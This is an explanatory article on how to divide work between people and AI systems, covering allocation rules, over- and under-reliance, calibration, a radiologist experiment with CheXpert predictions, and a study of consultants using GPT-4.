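# Dividing work between people and AI when either one's competence is misjudged

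## Dividing work between people and AI: the problem and how success is measured

Allocation means deciding whether each task or case goes to a person, an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or a person assisted by an AI system. A hospital allocates work when it sends some scans to a radiologist and others to software, and a programmer does so many times a day. People delegate when they hand over a whole case before seeing any answer, and defer when they see the AI's answer and accept it in place of their own.

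Either way, the choice depends on beliefs about how good each party is, and those beliefs can stay wrong for a long time. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a set of controlled simulations, participants who believed the AI was more accurate were substantially more likely to delegate decisions to it. They revised their beliefs in the right direction when they saw new evidence, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability.

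A good allocation assigns each case to whichever option has the highest expected value after subtracting the value of the time it takes. This is difficult because it requires knowing how often the person and the AI are each right on that kind of case, how much harm a mistake does, and how much an hour of the person's time is worth.

### One hundred cases

Suppose an office has 100 cases to decide, 70 of them routine and 30 unusual. The AI gets 95% of the routine cases right and 60% of the unusual ones. The person gets 80% of both kinds right. For now, this example ignores the time each decision takes.

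| Who settles what | Routine cases right (of 70) | Unusual cases right (of 30) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person settles everything | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| AI settles everything | 66.5 | 18 | 84.5 |
| AI takes routine, person takes unusual | 66.5 | 24 | 90.5 |
| Random half-and-half split | 61.25 | 21 | 82.25 |
| Person takes routine, AI takes unusual | 56 | 18 | 74 |

The bottom row is worse than either party working alone, and it is an easy mistake to make. People keep the cases that feel familiar and seek help with those that puzzle them. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, cite earlier studies in which workers relied more on AI advice for harder, less predictable tasks, even where the AI was less accurate on them.

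Two standards of success apply to such a table. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines augmentation as the person with AI doing better than the person alone, and synergy as the combination doing better than either the person or the AI alone. Here, augmentation requires more than 80 right answers and synergy more than 84.5. The random split achieves augmentation but not synergy, so an office that compared it only with unaided staff would report a success even though the software alone would have got more answers right.

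Augmentation can still be the right measure. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation, in which case the AI can't do the work alone. Where it can, synergy is the test that justifies keeping both the person and the AI on the job. Few experiments can test for synergy, because few run the AI by itself. Of the 1,955 effect sizes that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered for their latest meta-analysis, 171 came with an AI-alone comparison.

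### Putting a price on time and mistakes

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, derived the allocation rule for a person who either accepts an AI's recommendation or ignores it and solves the case. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses β, and solving the case costs λ in time and effort. Write *p* for the AI's chance of being right and *a* for the person's. Accepting is then worth *p* − (1 − *p*)β, and solving is worth *a* − (1 − *a*)β − λ. Accepting is at least as good whenever

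*p* ≥ *a* − λ/(1 + β).

The best division of work depends on the value of the person's time and the harm done by mistakes, as well as on accuracy. In the unusual cases, the AI's accuracy *p* is 0.6 and the person's accuracy *a* is 0.8. When a mistake loses as much value as a right answer gains (β = 1) and the person's time on a case is worth a tenth of a right answer, the threshold is 0.75. This is above *p*, so the person should keep the unusual cases. If the person's time is worth half a right answer instead, the threshold drops to 0.55, and the AI should take every case even though the person is better at the unusual ones. If the time is still worth half a right answer but a mistake loses nine times as much as a right answer gains, the threshold rises to 0.75 and the person should handle the unusual cases again.

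The third option, in which a person checks the AI's work, requires one more quantity, φ, which is the chance that the check catches an error and the worker then redoes the case. In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker who delegates a case and then checks it succeeds with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)·φ·*a*. On the unusual cases this probability is 0.6 + 0.32φ, which exceeds the person's own 0.8 only if the worker catches and redoes more than five in eight of the AI's mistakes. The formula also assumes that a checker never rejects a right answer, so the required share is higher in practice. Checking also takes time, and a worker who finds an error spends time on both the check and the rework.

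Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, applied the same reasoning to photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to detect diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage caused by diabetes. They looked for the set *S* of images to leave to the algorithm, and the way of spreading a fixed budget of doctors' effort over the remaining set *T*, that minimise

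Σ*S* *g*(*x*) + Σ*T* *f*(*x*, *k*),

where *g*(*x*) is the algorithm's error on image *x* and *f*(*x*, *k*) is the doctors' error after *k* units of effort. Doctors alone made errors on about 5.5% of images and the algorithm, an image classifier of the late 2010s, on about 4%. Dividing the images brought the figure down to about 3.5%. Part of the gain came from the unevenness of the algorithm's errors: it made none at all on roughly 40% of the images and far more than its average on a small group. The rest came from the time that automation freed, which paid for extra opinions on the images the doctors kept. The 100-case example leaves that second gain out, since the person's accuracy there stays at 80% however few cases remain.

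### Three errors behind a bad split

A person can misjudge the AI. Someone who believes it gets 75% right on every kind of case will keep all 100 cases and score 80. Someone who believes it gets 95% right on every kind will hand over all 100 and score 84.5. Splitting the cases between the person and the AI could have scored 90.5.

People can also misjudge themselves. A person who knows the AI's true figures, 95% and 60%, but thinks their own accuracy is 97% will keep every case and score 80, exactly like the person who underrated the AI. But a record of the AI's performance helps the person who underrated it, while marks on their own past answers help the person who overrated themselves. Researchers can't tell the two apart just by recording who takes which case, so they also have to ask people how accurate they think the AI is and how accurate they think they are.

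The remaining error can occur even when a person knows both average scores exactly. A person who knows that the AI scores 84.5 and that they score 80, but can't tell routine cases from unusual ones, does best by handing every case to the AI. Delegating a random share *q* of the cases gives an average score of 80 + 4.5*q*, which always lies between the two solo scores. To achieve synergy, where the joint score is higher than either solo score, the person must be able to tell the two kinds of case apart.

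*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little from the loss from relying on it in the wrong cases. Its measure covers cases in which the person and the AI give different answers, but the distinction also applies to delegation. The person in the bottom row of the table hands over 30 cases and gets 74 right, 16.5 short of the best split. If all 30 had been routine cases, the total would have been 84.5 (which equals the AI-alone score only by coincidence). So 6 of the lost answers come from handing over too few cases, and 10.5 from handing over the wrong ones. Urging this person to use the AI more would address the smaller of these two losses.

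### Over-reliance and under-reliance

When people can see the AI's answer, researchers can sort people's mistakes case by case. Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have been right. Under-reliance is overriding or ignoring the AI when it is right and one's own judgement is wrong. Both definitions depend on what the person would have answered unaided, so an experiment has to collect that answer before showing the AI's. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that in 20 of them participants answered first, then saw the AI's advice and could revise their answer. Ten of the 22, however, used a looser definition that counts accepting any wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the person would have got the answer wrong anyway.

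Even on the strict definitions, zero misplaced reliance is the wrong target. Suppose a person follows the best rule in the example, taking the AI's answer on routine cases and their own on unusual ones, and the two parties' errors are independent. The AI is wrong on 3.5 routine cases, and the person would have been right on 2.8 of them. The person is wrong on 6 unusual cases, and the AI was right on 3.6 of those. That makes 6.4 instances of misplaced reliance, even though the person made the best use of what they knew. Guo and colleagues describe a related puzzle in published experiments. Teams that do better than the person but worse than the AI seem to rely on the AI too little, yet most of their individual errors come from accepting wrong advice.

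To recover those 6.4 cases and reach 96.9, someone would have to tell which answer was right within each group. The number of cases that can be recovered depends on how often the person and the AI fail on the same ones. If their errors overlapped as much as the accuracy figures allow, 90.5 would be the maximum. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions of this kind and reports that current models do not naturally meet them on a range of real-world forecasting benchmarks.

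### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. A calibrated forecaster who is "80% sure" is right on 80% of those occasions. Calibration helps in dividing work, but a calibrated AI's confidence may still not distinguish one case from another. An AI that reported 84.5% confidence on every one of the 100 cases would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for sorting them. An AI that reported 95% on routine cases and 60% on unusual ones would be equally well calibrated, and its confidence would show how to split them.

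Even when the AI's confidence is informative and calibrated, the pair can do worse than either would alone if the person lacks metaknowledge, the knowledge of which cases they are likely to get right. In a variation on the example, the person gets 68 of the 70 routine cases right and 12 of the 30 unusual ones. The total is still 80, so a person who says "80% sure" every time is still calibrated over the whole set. If each case goes to whoever is more confident, the AI takes the routine cases and gets 66.5 right, and the person takes the unusual ones and gets 12. The total of 78.5 is below what either would have scored alone.

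Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that this is a general hazard. Any fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities into yes-or-no decisions, and does not essentially always side with the same party, will in some settings do worse than the less accurate of the two. The exception is that it is always safe to follow a party who is completely certain. Short of certainty, a forecast that is calibrated on average may be far off on the cases where the other party disagrees. The theorem leaves plenty of room for synergy in particular settings, but it rules out achieving this from each party's confidence alone, without data on how the two perform on the same cases.

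### What different experiments can show

List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, classifies experiments by who takes part, whether the setting is natural or constructed, and whether participants know they are being studied. In a natural field experiment, the researcher randomly varies what people encounter in their ordinary activities, and they don't know they are being studied. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent, and tracked job offers, job starts and retention. Such experiments give the best evidence of an arrangement's effects in a working organisation. They give weaker evidence of why those effects occur, because ordinary work seldom leaves a record of what each person would have decided without help or believed about the AI. Applying the results to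 another organisation or period also requires further argument.

Researchers can collect that record through experiments in which professionals do realistic tasks, such as radiologists reading chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The researchers know the right answers, can ask for confidence ratings, and can vary what the AI shows. But the participants have volunteered and know they are being observed, which in List's model shifts their behaviour towards whatever looks good to an observer. For example, a doctor may check the AI's predictions more carefully in a study than at the end of a long shift.

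Online experiments usually recruit paid volunteers through platforms such as Prolific. Large samples are cheap, so these studies suit questions about mechanism, such as whether changing one feature of the screen makes people follow wrong advice less often. Their hazards, according to List, include duplicate accounts, failure to check that participants understood the instructions, and submissions written with the help of a language model. The last is a particular problem here because it spoils the measurement of how well the person performs without AI. Matching the sample to the census does not remove the difference between people who sign up for paid studies and people who don't. Much of the evidence on over-reliance nonetheless comes from studies of this type. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and 7 used a simulated AI. Short experiments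 of any type also cannot measure long-term effects. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a one-hour coding study, which cannot show whether workers build lasting skills or come to depend on the tool.

### Why results need a date

The AI's accuracy rates of 95% and 60% apply to one model at one time. Suppose a successor gets 99% of the routine cases right and 85% of the unusual ones. The AI alone now scores 94.8, and if a person still handles the unusual cases, the total falls by 1.5 to 93.3. With the earlier model, the same division of work added six right answers to the AI's score. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a formal model, showing that synergy is possible only while the AI is good enough to help the person but not so good that bypassing the person works better.

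According to *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), one new AI release can overturn a ranking of capabilities, while a finding about clinical workflow or students' trust may stay informative for much longer. An experiment from 2023 may therefore be a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026 but still a fair guide to how people decide when to believe it.

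## Radiologists reading chest X-rays with AI predictions

Radiologists examine medical images for signs of disease and report their findings to the doctor who ordered the scan. Image classifiers have matched specialists on some chest X-ray findings since the late 2010s, but many of them see only the image, while a radiologist usually also knows something about the patient. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how well radiologists combine AI predictions with their own information. The paper, an August 2026 revision of a July 2023 working paper, covers 227 radiologists and the records of 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system.

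The AI was CheXpert, a classifier that Stanford researchers trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and published in 2019. It uses only the image to estimate the probability of each finding on a list. The radiologists could also receive contextual information, meaning relevant facts that the person has and the AI does not. In this experiment, it was the patient's clinical history, which consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Such facts can help when the image is ambiguous. For example, a white patch in the lung may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough points towards pus from pneumonia, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely.

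### Four conditions, three designs

Radiologists read X-rays under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions added, with the clinical history added, and with both added. For each finding, they set a slider to the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity, where something other than air fills part of the lung, and cardiomediastinal abnormality, which affects the heart or the middle of the chest.

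Radiologists are expensive to recruit and vary widely in skill, so comparing a group with the AI to a group without it would have required a very large sample. The researchers instead had each radiologist work under all four conditions. In design 1, 159 radiologists read 15 patients under each condition and never saw the same patient twice. This gives clean estimates of average effects but can't show how the AI changed a radiologist's mind about a particular patient.

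Design 2 fills that gap. Thirty-three radiologists at VinMec, a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 patients' X-rays under all four conditions, in four sessions at least two weeks apart between January and May 2022. *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2022), the preregistration for this design, says that comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill and lets researchers estimate how each person revises a judgement. Radiologists could remember the AI's predictions from an earlier session, but the researchers found no trace of earlier predictions in later reports.

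Design 3 rules out that danger by having 35 radiologists read X-rays of 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. Its drawback is that the reading with AI is also a second look at the same image. The three designs gave similar results, so a weakness in any one of them is unlikely to have produced the findings.

To score the reports, five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York read every case with the X-ray and the clinical history. A finding counts as present if the average of their probability estimates is above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with these specialists.

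### Gains and losses that cancelled out

The researchers compared the AI with the radiologists by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the finding receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. The best statistical combination of a radiologist's unaided report and the AI's prediction scored 0.88, better than 86% of the radiologists, so combining the two could improve modestly on the AI alone.

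Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities toward the AI's but, on average, did not make them more accurate. Without the AI, their probabilities differed from its by an average of 21 percentage points, and seeing its prediction narrowed this gap by 18.3%. Their average error, measured as the distance between the stated probability and the panel's yes-or-no verdict on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.226 with neither the AI nor the clinical history. Seeing the AI's prediction changed this error by +0.003, which is within sampling error (standard error 0.004), while the clinical history reduced it by 4.0%. Readings also took about 4% longer with the AI.

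The average combines opposite effects. Radiologists who saw the AI's prediction became more accurate when it gave a finding a probability below 20%, but less accurate when the probability was in the middle of the range. Seeing a prediction can't, on average, reduce the accuracy of someone who uses information correctly, because they would ignore an uninformative prediction and do as well as before.

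Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the cases by the probability the radiologist gave for a finding without AI. AI assistance helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that a finding was absent. Chance may account for part of this, because a radiologist who was confident and right on one reading can hardly improve on another, with or without AI, but can do worse. Sorting by the AI's prediction avoids the problem because the prediction for each image is fixed.

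### How two readings combine

To explain the losses, the researchers used a model of belief revision that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980. It works with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Write *h* for the radiologist's probability before seeing the AI and *p* for the probability afterwards. The model is

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *b* · log *L* + *d* · log[*h*/(1 − *h*)].

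Here *L* is the likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction, which is how many times as often the AI gives that prediction when the finding is present as when it is absent. The weights *b* and *d* measure how strongly the radiologist responds to the AI's signal and to their own. Under Bayes' rule, both weights equal 1. Automation neglect means giving the AI's signal too little weight relative to their own (*b* < *d*), and automation bias means giving it too much (*b* > *d*).

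Bayes' rule also requires the right *L*. The radiologist and the AI look at the same image, so a shadow that made the radiologist suspicious has probably raised the AI's probability too. The correct ratio reflects only what the prediction adds to what the radiologist has seen. Signal-dependence neglect is the mistake of using the ratio the prediction would have on its own, as if the two readings were independent.

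Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a finding at 20% (odds of 0.25). The AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 4 taken alone, but only 1.5 given what the radiologist has already seen. The radiologist recommends follow-up if the final probability is above 40%.

| How the radiologist uses the prediction | Final odds | Final probability | Follow-up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 | 27% | No |
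| Allows for the overlap, but halves the AI's weight | 0.25 × √1.5 ≈ 0.31 | 23% | No |
| Ignores the overlap, full weight | 0.25 × 4 = 1 | 50% | Yes |
| Ignores the overlap and halves the AI's weight | 0.25 × √4 = 0.5 | 33% | No |

Ignoring the overlap leads to a follow-up that the evidence doesn't support. Halving the AI's weight as well restores the right decision, even though the estimate of 33% is still too high. The two errors partly offset each other, so a course that persuaded this radiologist to give the AI full weight, without mentioning the overlap, would turn a right decision into a wrong one. The 33% estimate is also only slightly below the 40% threshold, which suits someone for whom a missed finding is one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. The median radiologist in the experiment acted as if a miss were about twice as bad, which puts the threshold at about 33%, the same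 as the estimate in the bottom row.

Giving an AI's prediction too little weight is a fairly harmless error on its own. Agarwal and colleagues proved that a person who makes this error, but allows for the overlap between the prediction and their own evidence and weighs that evidence correctly, never makes a worse decision for having seen the prediction. The person's judgment moves in the right direction but not far enough, so any decision that changes should have changed.

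Ignoring the overlap can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have a finding and the AI's prediction alone implies a 30% chance for this patient. Relative to the base rate, that is evidence for the finding, with a likelihood ratio of 2.4. But the radiologist has already noticed a faint patch and raised the estimate to 20% because of it. If the patch were a real opacity, the AI would usually have returned more than 30%, so a prediction this low should count slightly against the finding. If the correct ratio is 0.8, the probability should fall to 17%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap and gives the AI a quarter of its proper weight goes up to 24% instead, because low weight shrinks the change in the estimate without reversing its direction.

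### Evidence for the two errors

Estimating the weights requires the same radiologist to read the same patient's X-ray with and without AI, so the researchers used designs 2 and 3. Because they could not observe what a radiologist had noticed in an image, they used the radiologist's unaided probabilities as a stand-in. They trained a statistical model to predict the panel's verdict from these probabilities and the AI's predictions. The model estimates how much each AI prediction adds to what the radiologist already knew, provided the stated probabilities capture everything that the two readings share.

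They then compared a version of the updating model in which radiologists ignore the overlap with two versions in which they allow for it. The version that ignores the overlap fitted far better, with a misfit statistic of 3.25, compared with 32.22 and 29.27 for the other two. Its weights are 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*. With these weights, the radiologist in the table would report about 30%.

The model also explains the harm done by uncertain predictions. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it raised their own probabilities on average. The versions of the model that allow for the overlap imply that radiologists should have lowered their probabilities instead.

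A further test groups the unaided readings by the AI's predicted effect on them. In 25.1% of readings, a radiologist who ignores the overlap still moves in the right direction without overshooting, and the AI reduced average error by 0.095. In 22.5%, such a radiologist moves in the wrong direction, and error rose by 0.042. In the remaining 52.4%, the direction is right but the radiologist may overshoot, and error rose by 0.032. Weighted by their shares, these effects sum to about +0.002, consistent with the flat average. A Bayesian would have reduced error in all three groups, by about 0.077 overall, roughly a third of the starting error. Not all of that reduction would come from better use of the AI, because the statistical model behind the benchmark was fitted to how the panel's verdicts relate to each radiologist's stated probabilities, and the radiologists were not taught this relationship.

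The evidence that radiologists ignore the overlap is stronger than the evidence that they underweight the AI. After the researchers calibrated the radiologists' unaided probabilities against the panel's verdicts, the version without overlap again fitted best, but the weights became nearly equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own evidence. Much of the apparent neglect of the AI may therefore reflect how radiologists use a probability scale. The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis. They take no position on whether the errors come from faulty reasoning or from sound reasoning based on a mistaken understanding of how the AI works. Researchers who studied fact-checking have instead attributed under-reliance to people's overconfidence in themselves.

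### Sending each case to one reader

If radiologists use predictions this way, showing them every prediction is a poor policy. Agarwal and colleagues worked out a better one. Their rule looks at the AI's prediction and sends the case to the AI alone, to a radiologist who doesn't see the prediction, or to a radiologist who does. It chooses whichever option has the lowest total cost,

*m* · *V* + *C*,

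where *V* is the expected loss from wrong decisions, counted in missed findings, *m* is the cost of a miss in dollars, and *C* is the cost of the reader's time. They set *C* at $10 per patient for a radiologist, roughly what they had paid, and at zero for the AI.

A Bayesian radiologist should always see the prediction, so the rule for assigning cases would only have to choose between automation and assisted reading. With real radiologists, assisted reading is rarely the best choice. When the AI's predicted probability is below 20%, radiologists read better with the prediction than without it, but the AI alone does better than both and takes none of their time. When the AI is uncertain, radiologists do better than the AI if they read unaided, and seeing the prediction makes them worse.

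For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. Wrong decisions by unaided radiologists cause a loss equivalent to 12.4 misses per 100 patients. At $100 a miss, $10 readings would have to prevent the equivalent of 10 misses per 100 patients to pay for themselves, which is most of that loss. Missing a serious lung condition presumably costs far more than $100, so the results for expensive misses matter more. As the cost of a miss rises, the share of cases that go to radiologists grows but levels off at 51%, and radiologists read most of these without the AI. The AI still decides the other 49%, even when the cost of radiologists' time is negligible by comparison, because it reads those cases more accurately. Compared with having unaided radiologists read everything, this split reduces the loss from wrong decisions and saves $4.90 per patient.

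If radiologists combined the evidence correctly and a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, the best policy would instead be to give 21% of cases to the AI alone and the rest to radiologists who see its predictions. The argument for having people and AI work separately therefore depends mostly on errors in combining evidence, which better training or a better display might correct.

The savings also assume that each finding can be handled separately, which is rarely true in a hospital. A radiologist who opens an X-ray to check for one condition looks for others too, so the $10 is saved only if the AI can clear the whole image. Sorting cases might also change how radiologists read them, since anyone who knows the rule can infer that the AI was unsure about the cases they receive. The AI tools that US regulators have approved for clinical decisions typically support a doctor rather than decide alone.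 Trials in mammography have since tested dividing cases by AI risk score in live screening programmes.

The researchers released their data as Collab-CXR, and others now use it to develop finer rules. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) sets up the same three-way choice with a fixed charge for consulting a radiologist. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) treats the same radiologist with and without AI guidance as two experts. Its analysis likewise shows that guidance helps in only some cases.

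### Objections

The Mount Sinai panel could be wrong about a patient, but the researchers had no complete set of confirmed diagnoses to use instead. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order the tests that do exist only for some patients. When the researchers repeated the analysis with other standards, the AI's ranking depended heavily on which one they used. If the other participants' average judgement replaces the panel's, the AI falls from the 78th percentile of radiologists to the 43rd when those participants saw the clinical history, and to the 48th when they saw only the X-ray. The claim that the AI outperforms most radiologists is therefore much less secure than the headline figure suggests, and so is the exact share of cases that it should decide alone.

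The finding that AI brings no average gain is more robust than the finding that clinical history helps. Across six alternative analyses, the AI's effect on error ranges from −0.006 to +0.019. The +0.019 comes from using the judgement of participants who saw neither the AI nor the history as the standard, and anyone who moves towards the AI will tend to move away from that standard. The benefit of clinical history disappears under the same standard, as expected, but it also shrinks to an insignificant −0.002 after the researchers calibrate the radiologists' probabilities.

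CheXpert is also an old algorithm by late-2026 standards. Newer models can read clinical notes as well as images, which would reduce the radiologists' advantage of knowing the context. But better software has not reliably made assisted radiologists more accurate. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*, a report in the medical press, describes a prospective study of four commercial tools. None improved accuracy on chest X-rays, and false positives increased, although some radiologists read each case 6 to 17 seconds faster.

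Other studies did find gains. In *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, all six groups of readers, from junior radiographers upwards, became better at detecting pneumothorax, which is air trapped around the lung. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Chest Radiograph Reporting* describes a 2026 study in which accuracy on bedside X-rays improved when an AI filled in a structured report before the reader began. These studies differ from the Stanford cases in ways that could matter. The pneumothorax study covered a single condition, and the 2026 study gave readers a draft to correct, whereas CheXpert gave them a column of probabilities. The reader's skill matters too. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, cites a comparison on chest X-rays in which the AI alone detected 64.4% of abnormalities,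 emergency physicians 49.2% and an expert radiologist 83.9%. The same software could therefore help the physicians but distract the expert.

It is unclear whether more practice with the tool would have helped the radiologists. Before starting, they saw 50 example X-rays with the AI's output and had to answer questions about it correctly, and about 60% had used AI tools at work. The AI's effect on accuracy did not differ significantly between the sessions of design 2. But these were old cases, so the radiologists could not learn from what later happened to the patients, as they might in a hospital.

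In hospital use, radiologists' reliance on AI does change over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in one US health system before and after it introduced a tool that flags blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned from experience that the flags were usually right, or they may have started checking them less carefully. We can't tell which from the records, which show whether radiologists agreed with the AI but not who was right. Some radiologists still rejected half of the flags after five years. A weight of 0.26 on the AI's signal is therefore best read as describing radiologists who are new to a tool. We don't know whether experience also teaches radiologists to allow for overlap.

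Finally, participants in a study might not try as hard as they would with real patients. Agarwal and colleagues found that participants agreed with the panel as often as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays for patient care. In designs 1 and 3, the researchers also randomly offered some participants a chance at a $120 bonus for accuracy. The bonus made no significant difference, with or without the AI (joint *p* = 0.95). Carelessness is therefore an unlikely explanation for the main result, but the test could not exclude a modest effect, because the standard error on the bonus's effect was about 0.011, which is larger than the entire benefit of clinical history.

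### Who benefits

About 48% of the radiologists in designs 2 and 3 did better with the AI, so a hospital would gain by giving the tool only to those it helps, but they are hard to identify in advance. Yu, Moehring and colleagues analysed 140 of the radiologists across 15 findings in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024). Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who benefited. Skill was not a reliable predictor either, as radiologists with larger unaided errors did not consistently gain more.

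That last result contradicts the common belief that weaker radiologists gain more from AI, and Yu and colleagues showed how this belief could arise from a statistical mistake. A radiologist who happens to do worse than usual without the AI will look weak and will also seem to improve with it. The researchers found a strong link between skill and improvement when they measured both on the same patients, but the link was no longer significant when they used different patients for each.

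The accuracy of the individual prediction mattered much more. On a scale from 0 to 100, seeing an AI prediction within 20 points of the panel's probability reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average, while seeing one more than 80 points off increased it by 16.8 points. Such large misses were rare (371 readings, against 176,130 with a small AI error), but the radiologists evidently could not recognise them.

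Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, re-examined the role of skill using all 227 radiologists, considering both accuracy and calibration, measured as the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and average accuracy. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those who were one standard deviation less accurate gained 0.69 percentage points more from the AI. Among equally accurate ones, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more. These differences are large relative to the average improvement of 0.52 points, which Martin found by scoring each probability as a simple yes or no across 15 findings. The pattern makes sense if weaker readers have more to gain and well-calibrated ones know better when they need help. However, it is not firm enough to use for selecting people, because neither association was significant in a subsample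 of 140 radiologists meant to match the one that Yu and colleagues used. Yu and colleagues recommend testing each radiologist directly, on a representative set of cases read with and without the tool, before deciding whether to provide it.

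## Consultants using GPT-4 on tasks it can and cannot do

The AI in the radiology experiment did only one job, and the radiologists still could not recognise its worst errors. Users of a general-purpose language model must also work out which jobs it does well. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) studied this problem among management consultants in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They introduced the term "jagged frontier" for the uneven boundary between tasks an AI does well and tasks it does badly. Two tasks can look equally difficult to a consultant even though the AI does one well and the other badly.

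The paper first circulated in September 2023 and appeared in the journal *Organization Science* in March 2026. Its results are for GPT-4 as of the end of April 2023, when this OpenAI language model was the most capable available.

### Three groups and two assignments

The researchers ran the experiment in May and June 2023 with 758 junior consultants from the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG). They made up about 7% of the firm's non-managerial consulting staff. The researchers randomly gave 385 of them a product-development assignment and 373 a business case, then randomly split each set into three groups. One group worked without AI, one had GPT-4 in a chat window, and one had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it.

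Every consultant first completed a similar task without AI, which gave a baseline. Taking part in good faith counted towards their annual bonus, but the bottom 5% lost that credit. Supervisors were told about the top 20%, and there was no reward for finishing early.

### Gains on the product assignment

The product assignment asked consultants to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. It had 18 tasks, from listing ten ideas to writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 gave useful answers to simple prompts. On average across the two AI groups, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks than those without it and reached the last one in 25.1% less time. Business students who did not know which answers involved AI scored the AI groups' work about 32% higher. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon,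 Krayer and colleagues, 2023), BCG's own early account, put the quality gain at 40%.

The size of the gain depends on who grades the work. Footwear-design specialists who regraded all 18 tasks found gains of 36% to 39%, while GPT-4's grades showed gains of 17% to 19%. When specialists scored only the creativity of individual shoe ideas, the gain was 12% to 14%. Using GPT-4 also had a drawback for the firm as a whole that average grades don't measure. Candelon and colleagues report that the ideas were 41% less diverse with GPT-4.

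These results show augmentation but can't show synergy, because the experiment didn't test GPT-4 by itself. There is some reason to doubt that the consultants added much, since their submissions tended to rank about 17 percentile points lower for every 10% they diverged from GPT-4's draft. This is only a correlation, and consultants may have rewritten most heavily when the draft was poor.

Weaker consultants appeared to gain more. According to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026), those who scored in the lower half on the baseline task improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%. The real difference is probably smaller, because this comparison uses the same baseline score to rank people and to measure their improvement. Yu and colleagues identified the same weakness in radiology.

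### A case built for GPT-4 to fail

For the other 373 consultants, the researchers wanted a case that people would solve and GPT-4 would get wrong. They based it on the cases BCG uses in job interviews. In it, the chief executive of a fictional clothing company wants to know which of its three brands (for men, women and children) to invest in to increase revenue. Consultants had up to an hour to write a memo with a recommendation, using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders.

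Details in the interviews change what the figures in the spreadsheet mean, although the spreadsheet looks complete on its own. GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed how the interviews changed their meaning. The researchers tested and adjusted the case several times so that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong. Consultants could still succeed by relying on their own reading of the evidence or by prompting GPT-4 to work through it more carefully.

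| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time (minutes) | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence of the memo (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Across the two AI groups, the share of right answers was 19 percentage points lower than in the unaided group. BCG's 2023 report gives the same result as a 23% fall relative to the unaided group's score. Using GPT-4 was optional, but across both assignments, almost 98% of the consultants with access used it at least once.

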